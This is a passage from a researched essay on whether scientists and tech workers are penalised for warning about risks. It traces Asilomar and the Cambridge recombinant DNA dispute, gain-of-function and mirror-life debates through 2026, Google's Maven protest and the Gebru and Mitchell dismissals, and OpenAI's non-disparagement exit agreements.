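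Vellucci held public hearings that summer. He asked whether it would be safer to do the experiments in a maximum-security laboratory far from any city. He also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who lived in Brookline, how he would feel if the laboratory were there. The dean admitted he would sympathise with the mayor's position. The council halted recombinant DNA work in the city for three months and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders.

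In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research continue under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. Cambridge banned P4 experiments, made the NIH guidelines compulsory and set up its own biohazards committee. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to MIT's provost that the city now prohibited work the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard's biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

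The Harvard dissenters had therefore won more from the city than critics had from the NIH. But the critics disagreed among themselves. Sinsheimer thought local rules were foolish because scientists could do a banned experiment across the river in Boston. He was also uncomfortable with some of the non-scientists who took up the cause, and thought their extreme arguments hurt his own.

### Self-government or self-protection

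Congress considered several bills to regulate the research, scientists lobbied hard against them, and none became law. By then biologists had two new reasons to think the danger was smaller than they had feared. Laboratory strains of *E. coli* competed poorly with wild ones. Most animal and plant genes also contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make a working protein in a bacterium. The NIH revised its guidelines between 1976 and 1978, and Fredrickson, then its director, describes the years from 1979 to 1981 as a winding down. Sinsheimer accepted the new evidence but thought everyone had been lucky, since nobody had known these facts when the experiments began.

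Admirers and critics of Asilomar largely agree that it helped biologists keep control of their field. *Pathogen Security* praises the biologists for acting early, which "avoided restrictive legislation" and produced guidelines that the NIH could update as knowledge improved. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as writing that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

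That motive does not mean the safety concern was insincere. Berg had given up his own experiment in 1971, three years before there was any public debate to head off. If the signers' main aim had been to keep outsiders away, it was risky to publish a warning in a leading journal and then invite 16 journalists to the meeting. Fredrickson thought the scientists had endangered their freedom by restricting themselves, and the hearings, bills and lawsuits that followed support him. The critics' better argument is that the people who judged the risks and shaped the rules were largely those who wanted to do the experiments, and that the colleague who most persistently asked for stricter rules was left off the committees.

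Biologists still cite Asilomar as a precedent in disputes over risky research, and historians re-examined it for its fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, show that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape the guidelines in both the United States and Europe. *A Controversy On Tape* examines how oral history interviews contributed to myths about the debate, which is a reason for some caution about the recollections of Sinsheimer and the other participants.

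Scheffler's study casts doubt on the fear that made biologists hostile to outside rules. When the biotechnology company Biogen was choosing a site for an American laboratory in 1980, an investor warned against Cambridge because of its biohazards committee. Biogen chose Cambridge anyway because it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. One of its executives also argued that the dispute over the research was already settled in Cambridge, while neighbouring towns might still turn against it. By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

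## Enhanced viruses and mirror life, 2011–2026

Virologists have argued in public for more than a decade over experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more easily. When another group of biologists warned in December 2024 against building "mirror" bacteria, which do not yet exist, few colleagues objected, and several people who had hoped to build them signed the warning. Timing may explain the difference, because laboratories, grants and careers already depended on the virus experiments, whereas hardly anyone made a living from mirror bacteria. If so, scientists who warn early should face milder sanctions from colleagues than those who warn late.

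### The ferret experiments

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. About half the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but it rarely spread between people. Experiments that give a microbe new abilities are called gain-of-function research. Supporters hoped the experiments would show which natural strains to watch, while critics feared that an altered virus would escape or that someone would copy it.

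The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first wanted the journals to leave out details and then accepted revised papers. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work. The halt lasted until January 2013, and the US government published new rules a month later, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The flu researchers already had their results when they announced the halt, whereas the biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA put off experiments they had not yet done.

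### Rival statements in 2014

In December 2013, more than 50 researchers asked the European Commission to assess the risks and benefits of work on mutant flu strains, according to Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research*. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and staff found forgotten samples of smallpox.

On 14 July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, whose 18 original signatories included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, wrote that accidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. The group feared that an accident with a new, easily spread strain could start an uncontrollable outbreak. It wanted scientists to curtail experiments that create such strains until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks, benefits and alternatives,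 and it proposed a meeting like Asilomar (Philippines Today).

Later that month 36 scientists, including Fouchier, replied under the name Scientists for Science. They argued that the research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, they added that its benefits were often unexpected and built up over time, so they were hard to weigh accurately against the risks. That is true of much basic research, but taken literally it would excuse almost any experiment from a comparison of risks and benefits. Fouchier had a career at stake, but he also knew the work and its precautions better than most of his critics.

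No one seems to have lost a job for signing either statement. The evening before the Cambridge statement appeared, the NIH, which oversaw the biosecurity board, dismissed 11 of the board's members by e-mail. One of them, the virologist Michael Imperiale, called it a bizarre time "to eliminate all institutional memory", according to Avian Flu Diary (2014). Several former board members signed the Cambridge statement, but Imperiale also wrote that the NIH had removed all the remaining original members, which suggests a routine rotation rather than punishment. The board's earlier loss of influence is more suspicious. After its cautious stance on the ferret papers made headlines, the NIH did not ask it to meet for two years, according to Avian Flu Diary.

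### From a funding pause to a ban

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and ordered a study of the risks and benefits. The Cambridge group had asked for much the same thing in a statement three months earlier. The statement was probably only one cause of the pause, because officials were also reacting to the laboratory accidents.

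| Date | US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause on new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | Funding can resume after a special review of each proposal |
| May 2024 | Reviews extended to more pathogens and experiments, starting in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive order to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write a new policy |
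| July 2026 | New policy bans federal funding for that research and replaces the earlier rules |

The pandemic and concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, China, prompted the 2024 policy, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy never took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that President Trump signed the executive order one day before the policy was due to start. The order allowed 120 days for a replacement, which came almost eleven months late.

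The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven dangerous outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. It bans federal funding for experiments that seek or are substantially likely to produce one of them, if the result could seriously harm society. A new independent board is to review projects that might fall under the ban. Scientists who unexpectedly get a dangerous result must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The government can now punish scientists for staying silent about a dangerous result, though the duty covers only official reports about their own work.

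Even some people who had wanted stricter controls disliked the policy. Lipsitch said it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026).

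The NIH had already suspended funding for 40 projects under the 2025 order, and it kept them suspended when the new policy came out. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* report. Others studied antibodies without using a pathogen directly. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards, and an NIH official flagged another 172 awards of all kinds for possible suspension. The suspensions are formal sanctions by a funder for what the scientists studied, not for anything they said.

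In August 2026 the NIH proposed a policy covering all biohazards to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of Asilomar (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

### How COVID-19 changed the price of speaking

Before the pandemic, laboratory accidents were a mainstream concern (Reason, 2025). Once people began arguing over whether COVID-19 came from an animal market or a laboratory in Wuhan, an opinion about safety rules could sound like an accusation. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. A junior researcher who took the laboratory explanation seriously now had reason to fear what senior colleagues would think.

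That penalty seems to have eased in May 2021, when 18 scientists, including Lipsitch and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, wrote in *Science* that both explanations deserved a proper investigation. But President Biden ordered an intelligence review the same month, so the letter may not have been the main reason. Lipsitch and Relman kept their standing, and in December 2022 they co-wrote *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022), which urged tighter rules.

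People on the other side faced growing repercussions, mainly from politicians and government agencies. In January 2025 the US health department barred Peter Daszak, who had helped organise the *Lancet* statement, from federal funding for five years. It cited his organisation's failures in overseeing and reporting on research in Wuhan, not his opinions. Anthony Fauci, who had led the institute that funded much of the country's pathogen research, was the subject of a contempt vote in August 2026, according to Pandora Report's *Fauci Contempt Vote, AIxBio Threats, and One Health Fronts* (2026).

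This may have given virologists who privately favour tighter rules a new reason to keep quiet, since politicians could use their words to justify suspending colleagues' grants. Other virologists sincerely think the critics are wrong. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, argued in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026) that several layers of regulation already cover the field, and that critics rely on imaginary scenarios because they lack evidence.

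### Why mirror life might be dangerous

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known life builds proteins from left-handed components and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would do the reverse. Immune systems recognise invaders by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it escaped and could survive outside the laboratory, it might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and it might be impossible to remove. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) judged that nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade and called its analysis "necessarily uncertain".

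### How the warning came together

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting, risky projects for the US National Science Foundation, and settled on mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalled in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). No immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. That year the foundation awarded $3 million to researchers who planned to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press).

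Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out the danger in the 1990s, and *Wired* raised it in 2010. According to Relman, synthetic biologists did not take it seriously then because the technology seemed far away.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began looking into the risk from mirror life with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his fears to Relman over dinner, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him. He and the chemist Jack Szostak then worked with a group that tried to disprove the idea that mirror life could wipe out humanity. One member, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, became convinced too and said she was embarrassed not to have raised the risk first. When Relman and a scientist from Open Philanthropy visited Glass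 in early 2024, Glass at first thought the threat could not be real. He came to fear that 20 years of his own work might be leading to a catastrophe.

Before publishing, the group briefed the White House, the NIH, the National Science Foundation, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass said. According to Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass also told a security committee of synthetic biologists a few weeks early, on condition that they keep it secret.

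The *Science* article appeared on 12 December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. The article's 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Most had been sceptical at first. Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life, and Glass, George Church and Craig Venter had spent decades working on synthetic organisms. Because the group reached agreement privately, nobody had to speak first and wait to see who followed, much as when organisers publish a pledge only after enough people have signed.

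They also asked for relatively little. They wanted researchers not to create mirror organisms, funders not to pay for attempts, and governments to consider controls on some of the technology needed. But they supported research on mirror molecules for medicines and most work on ordinary synthetic cells. Adamala and Glass could therefore continue their careers after giving up mirror bacteria.

### Objections and results

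Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with ordinary ones. He later told Ornes that they were "about position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity, though he wanted people to keep discussing the risk. Other scientists noted that some sugars in pathogens already come in both mirror-image forms and that immune systems can recognise both.

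The molecular biologist Ting Zhu, of Westlake University in China, objected to broad limits on early research. He thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He wants to develop mirror versions of ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, because they might produce useful drugs. Adamala would set the limit at mirror ribosomes. Zhu has a lot at stake, since Big Think describes creating mirror versions of life's main molecules as his mission. But his expertise comes from the same work, and he distinguishes that work from creating a living organism.

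There is no sign that any of the 38 authors lost a job or a grant over the warning, and professional bodies received it sympathetically. The American Association of Immunologists publicised its members' part in it (AAI, 2025). Ornes suggests that scientists may now be censoring themselves "out of fear and speculation", which would mean that the pressure falls on people who think the danger is exaggerated. Any such pressure did not stop Zhu from making his case in *Nature* in September 2025.

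By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for controls to prevent anyone from creating mirror bacteria. Some of the *Science* article's authors set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of that workshop, starts from the article, so in this case the warning clearly led to the review.

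UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. The World Health Organization published questions and answers on the risk in February 2026, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a brief in March. In July the US policy on dangerous research added the creation of mirror organisms to its funding ban, in a footnote. The scientists who warned about mirror life had briefed officials under the previous administration, and none of the main earlier US policies on pathogen research had singled it out, so their warning is the most likely source of the ban. The ban covers only federal money, and some scientists thought it was premature.

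The authors of the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

### Do early warnings cost less?

The best support for the timing hypothesis comes from within mirror biology. Scientists have largely agreed not to create mirror organisms, which nobody was close to making, but they argue much more about mirror ribosomes, which some laboratories want to develop now. However, mirror ribosomes are also less dangerous than mirror organisms and may be more useful, so researchers whose own work was not at stake might draw the same distinction.

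The comparison between enhanced viruses and mirror life is weaker than it looks, because the two cases differ more in how many scientists rejected the warning than in how harshly they treated the people who gave it. The Cambridge group met organised disagreement, which is not a sanction, and there is little evidence that colleagues punished its members. Most of the clearly documented setbacks in enhanced-virus research came later, from government, and affected people who did or funded the research.

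The recombinant DNA dispute is also evidence that warning early does not by itself prevent hostility. The warning came only about a year after the technique was invented, yet Sinsheimer recalled hostility when he asked for stricter precautions. Many biologists were already eager to use the technique. The number of people who want to do the research may matter more than the number who have started.

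Mirror life differs from enhanced viruses in other ways that could explain the milder reaction. Few people worked on it, so a small group could talk to many of them in person. The possible harm was much greater, and the warning about it argued that there were other ways to get most of the benefits. The American Society for Microbiology, which opposed the breadth of the 2026 virus rules, published a sympathetic account of the warning in *Mirror Bacteria*. Its members have much more to lose from limits on ordinary pathogens, but they could also reasonably think that a ban on one hypothetical organism is clearer and less harmful than a vague rule covering much of their field.

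The warning also had financial support. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for some of Esvelt's early research and later helped to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The J. Craig Venter Institute says in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that it and its staff received no funding for their contribution, so funding does not explain why Glass changed his mind. But a researcher who expects a funder to welcome a warning has less to fear than Arthur Tamplin did when the Atomic Energy Commission was paying for his work.

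Scientists may also seem to risk little by giving early warnings, because such warnings are easy to ignore. The Purdue chemists do not appear to have suffered for warning about mirror life, but the National Science Foundation still funded work towards creating it more than 20 years later.

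## Google: the Maven protest and the removal of two ethics leaders, 2018–2021

Google's employees objected to work their company was already selling, whereas the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked colleagues to give up something hardly anyone was doing. In 2018 nearly 4,000 employees opposed Maven, a military AI contract, and Google let it lapse. In the winter of 2020–21 the two leaders of Google's Ethical AI team lost their jobs after a dispute over a research paper. Almost 2,700 colleagues signed a letter supporting the first to lose her job, but she did not get it back.

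### The letter against Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to sort footage from military drones. Google won its part of the work in September 2017 through another contractor, an arrangement that helped conceal Google's role, according to The Intercept (2018). Executives played it down as a $9 million contract, although they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Many employees first heard of it in late February 2018.

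Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to pull out of Maven and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tech workers revolt*). By 4 April the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in The New York Times. In May Gizmodo (2018) reported that nearly 4,000 people had signed and that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest.

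The signers made up about 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 people then working for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Those who didn't sign were not necessarily afraid to, since some probably agreed with Google's statement that its software only flagged images for people to review and was meant to save lives. Managers also held debates with speakers on both sides, and nobody seems to have lost a job for signing.

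Nine engineers went further and refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive government work, Bloomberg reported in June 2018. More than 700 academics outside the company wrote in support of the protest.

On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Three people told Gizmodo that Greene had called the backlash terrible for the company (quoted in Boing Boing, 2018, *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract*). The New York Times reported that Google hoped to head off an employee rebellion (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018, *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*). This is strong evidence that the protest caused the decision, although it comes from unnamed people describing a private meeting. The protest is also hard to separate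 from the bad publicity, much of which was about the employees.

### What became of the weapons pledge

A week later Google published principles for its use of AI. It promised not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated "internationally accepted norms". But it said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The employees had asked for a ban on all warfare technology. Google's narrower pledge might not have ruled out Maven, since the software sorted images and people chose the targets.

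The pledge seemed to have some effect at first. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications it needed, so the principles may not have been the deciding reason.

Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", Computer Weekly reported. They argued that democracies should lead. The promises won by the protest had lasted less than seven years, and managers could withdraw them without the consent of the people who had demanded them.

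### The walkout organisers

In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The following April two of the organisers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, told colleagues that managers had retaliated against them. Stapleton, who worked at YouTube, said she had learned she would lose half her team, and that the company reversed the decision only after she hired a lawyer. Whittaker, who had also helped lead the Maven protest, said she had been told to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliation and said reorganisations were common. Both women left in 2019.

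Neither account settles what the managers intended, but Google formally sanctioned other activists soon afterwards. It dismissed four employees in November 2019, saying they had broken its data-security rules. In December 2020 the US labour board's lawyers accused Google of illegally spying on employees and firing two for their activism. Although this was not a ruling, anyone thinking of organising a protest by then had reason to expect a harsher penalty than in early 2018.

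### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru was known for a 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini, which found that commercial software for identifying gender from photographs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell wrote a paper about large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and others. Google already used such a model in its search engine.

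The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, made four main arguments:

- **Cost.** Training large models uses a lot of energy and money, and the people most exposed to climate change are among the least likely to benefit.
- **Data.** Text from the internet overrepresents some people. The builders of one well-known model had chosen web pages through links on Reddit, where about two-thirds of American users were men. Datasets had also become too big for anyone to document properly.
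- **Research priorities.** Work on ever-larger models drew effort away from other approaches to language understanding.
- **Misplaced trust.** The authors held that a model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning, but that readers see meaning in fluent text. They gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software had mistranslated his "good morning" as a threat.

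"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that developers weigh the environmental and financial costs before starting, choose and document their data carefully, and consider who might be harmed. It did not propose a ban. Its claim that language models have no access to meaning has held up least well, since later systems can solve hard new problems, but its arguments about costs and data don't depend on that claim.

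### The disputed departure

Google reviewed its researchers' papers before publication. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, said Gebru and her co-authors had submitted their paper for review a day before the conference deadline instead of the required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that short notice was common and that reviewers normally checked for confidential information, not for missing citations.

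Dean's scientific objection had some merit. The paper repeated an estimate that developing one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a 2021 study by Dean and other Google researchers put the true figure at about 3 tonnes. But the estimate could have been corrected, and the conference's referees accepted the paper. Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" in 2020 and had asked some authors to adopt a more positive tone.

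In November 2020 a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had objected and how it would handle future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women, criticising the company's diversity efforts and urging colleagues to stop working on them.

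On 2 December Kacholia replied that Google accepted Gebru's resignation and was ending her employment at once, because parts of the e-mail were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Google has maintained that Gebru resigned, while she says it fired her. Her account fits the sequence of events better, since she had offered to negotiate a later departure date and Google ended her employment immediately. It is harder to tell how much the paper mattered compared with the e-mail and the ultimatum. All three were still internal when Google acted, so it was not punishing a public warning, although it had tried to keep its employees' names off a paper that would have made such a warning public.

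Mitchell publicly criticised how Google had treated Gebru. In January 2021 the company locked her account, and Axios reported that she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February for breaking its code of conduct and security rules, which included copying confidential documents and other employees' private data. Many companies would dismiss someone for that, but she was gathering the material because of the dispute, so her case is hard to classify as simply misconduct or retaliation.

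### Seven thousand signatures

In an open letter supporting Gebru, 2,695 Google employees and 4,302 academics and others asked Google to explain its decision about the paper and to commit to research integrity. Nine members of Congress also wrote to Pichai, asking about the review process and about bias in language models, but no law followed.

Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode had caused and ordered an internal inquiry, but Google never published the findings. On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Dean announced new procedures for sensitive departures and said that executives' performance reviews would consider diversity goals. Google also promised researchers a clearer review process by mid-year. The protest very probably caused these changes, because Pichai ordered the inquiry in response to it. There is much less evidence that researchers became freer to criticise the company's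 products.

Some scientists imposed informal sanctions on Google itself. The conference that had accepted the paper suspended the company's sponsorship, and the Canadian researcher Luke Stark turned down a $60,000 Google grant. Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, resigned that April.

Both women continued to work in AI and to criticise large AI companies. Mitchell joined the AI company Hugging Face in 2021. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute that December with $3.7 million from charitable foundations.

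### Scarce talent and a shared culture

Ten months before Gebru's departure, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, tried to explain the early successes. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, gave two main reasons. AI researchers had a strong shared culture, with the same conferences and similar norms of responsibility. They also had bargaining power, because companies wanted to hire more of them than they could find. Belfield quoted Hassabis saying in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power".

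Bargaining power here means the ability to impose costs on the other side for refusing to agree, and to avoid or absorb one's own. Belfield applied five factors from labour economics to AI workers:

| Factor | Effect on AI workers' power, according to Belfield |
|---|---|
| Product | Helps, because services need constant upkeep and companies that sell to the public fear bad publicity |
| Structure of bargaining | Hurts, because few workers belong to unions and many have signed confidentiality agreements |
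| Production | Helps, because companies depend on skilled people who are hard to replace |
| Economic conditions | Help while demand for talent exceeds supply |
| Commitment to acting together | Helps, because many are willing to leave |

As evidence for the last factor, Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

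The theory fits Maven well. Thousands of employees wanted the same thing, some had resigned, and Google needed engineers more than it needed a small contract. The theory fits the cases of Gebru and Mitchell less well. Their expertise was scarce, they had thousands of supporters, and demand for AI researchers had not collapsed by December 2020, yet Google reversed neither its decision about the paper nor the two dismissals.

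One likely reason is that Google had more to lose by conceding. It could drop Maven and lose little of its existing revenue, whereas Gebru wanted more say over how it handled papers critical of a technology behind its main product. Managers also had two identifiable people to remove instead of several thousand. Having scarce skills seems to have helped Gebru and Mitchell mainly after they left, when each soon found new work. It might have protected their jobs if many colleagues had threatened to leave too, but only a few resigned.

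### Did the split over AI risk cost Gebru support?

Gebru and Mitchell studied harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. Other researchers worry more about future systems that could escape human control or kill very large numbers of people. People often call the first kind of work AI ethics and the second AI safety, and relations between the two groups became hostile. In 2023 Gebru, Mitchell and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors criticised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development because it focused on hypothetical dangers.

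The best evidence that this split weakened support for Gebru comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology's dangers. When CNN asked why he had not backed earlier critics such as Gebru, he said their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as his own. But he also said it was easier to speak after leaving, and in 2020 he still worked for Google. His remarks therefore support two explanations, the split and ordinary caution about criticizing an employer.

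There are also signs that the split mattered less in 2020. Belfield, who worked at a centre for the study of existential risk, treated campaigners on bias, safety and autonomous weapons as one community in his paper. Yann LeCun of Facebook, one of Gebru's best-known opponents that year, argued with her publicly about the causes of bias and has long dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe. Nobody seems to have sorted the letter's signatures by research field, so there is no good evidence that safety researchers withheld support because of the split, or that they gave as much support as anyone else.

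### Bargaining power after 2021

In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel. Two years later it negotiated a deal letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees objected, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google still signed the deal. Google and OpenAI staff also signed a joint letter on military AI that year.

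| Protest letter | Signatures from Google staff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Nearly 4,000 | Google let the contract lapse |
| Gebru's departure, 2020 | 2,695 | Google held an inquiry but did not reinstate her |
| Classified Pentagon work, 2026 | About 1,000 by early May | Google went ahead |

Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) that layoffs had weakened employees, and that Google had shut down many of the mailing lists and the internal social network they had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues did not know about the deal, which would keep the number of signatures down even if no one was afraid. In July, 4,500 Google workers petitioned for protection from layoffs, which shows that the worry about jobs was also real (ABC7 San Francisco,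 2026).

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, also finds that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened, but the position paper relies on other people's accounts and does not measure bargaining power. Fewer protests could also mean that more employees now accept military work.

Google also had more to lose by refusing. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Even if Google's researchers were as hard to replace as in 2018, they would have needed to threaten Google with much larger losses to get the same result.

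The most sought-after researchers may still have considerable power. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts and publicised a clause that barred staff for life from disparaging the company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori had been prepared for dismissal but found the risk of a lawsuit more frightening. Within weeks a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving, though this did not change the military contracts.

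Liguori's former colleagues are trying to unionise, after Belfield had identified the lack of a union as their main weakness. On 12 November two unions asked a British government body to order a ballot covering about 1,000 DeepMind staff (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, which is sympathetic to the campaign, Steinhorn (2026) reports that the company has avoided layoffs there for years and worries about losing researchers. The organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. According to employees, DeepMind says a union could bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts the company takes.

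## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn, 2024

OpenAI had a similar policy before Sofia Liguori publicised Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism in 2026. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Few outsiders knew about the agreement because it also forbade anyone who signed it to mention it.

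### How the contract worked

Equity, or a stake in the company, often makes up most of a technology employee's pay, as Business Insider noted. Employees earn it gradually, and once it has "vested" they tend to think of it as theirs, like salary already in the bank. At OpenAI, leaving went roughly as follows:

1. The company sent the employee a general release to sign within 60 days, as a condition of keeping vested equity. In at least two cases the documents expired after only seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.
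2. The exit papers included a promise not to disparage OpenAI. It had no end date, and Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that it covered even criticism based on publicly known facts.
3. The employee also agreed to keep the agreement secret. Merely admitting that it existed was a violation, according to the Vox report that Willison (2024) quotes.
4. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity.

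One former employee declined to sign the exit agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his equity and instead told him it could exclude him from future share sales. The company was not listed on a stock exchange, so those sales were the main way to turn equity into money.

The secrecy made former employees' silence hard to interpret. When asked why he had left the company's main safety team in February 2024, William Saunders answered "no comment", which could have meant that he had no complaint or that he had one and could not say so. In September he told the US Senate that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced systems safe. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements.

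### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any mental work a person can. On 11 May he confirmed on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had not signed the non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose equity that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

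Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, but was "not sure what I'd want to say yet" and was a bit scared of media attention. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined. But the ban on mentioning the exit agreement applied only to people who had accepted it. He had not, so he could reveal its existence when hundreds of others could not. In the threshold model, he had a threshold of zero, and OpenAI had been using the exit agreement to pay people like him to stay quiet.

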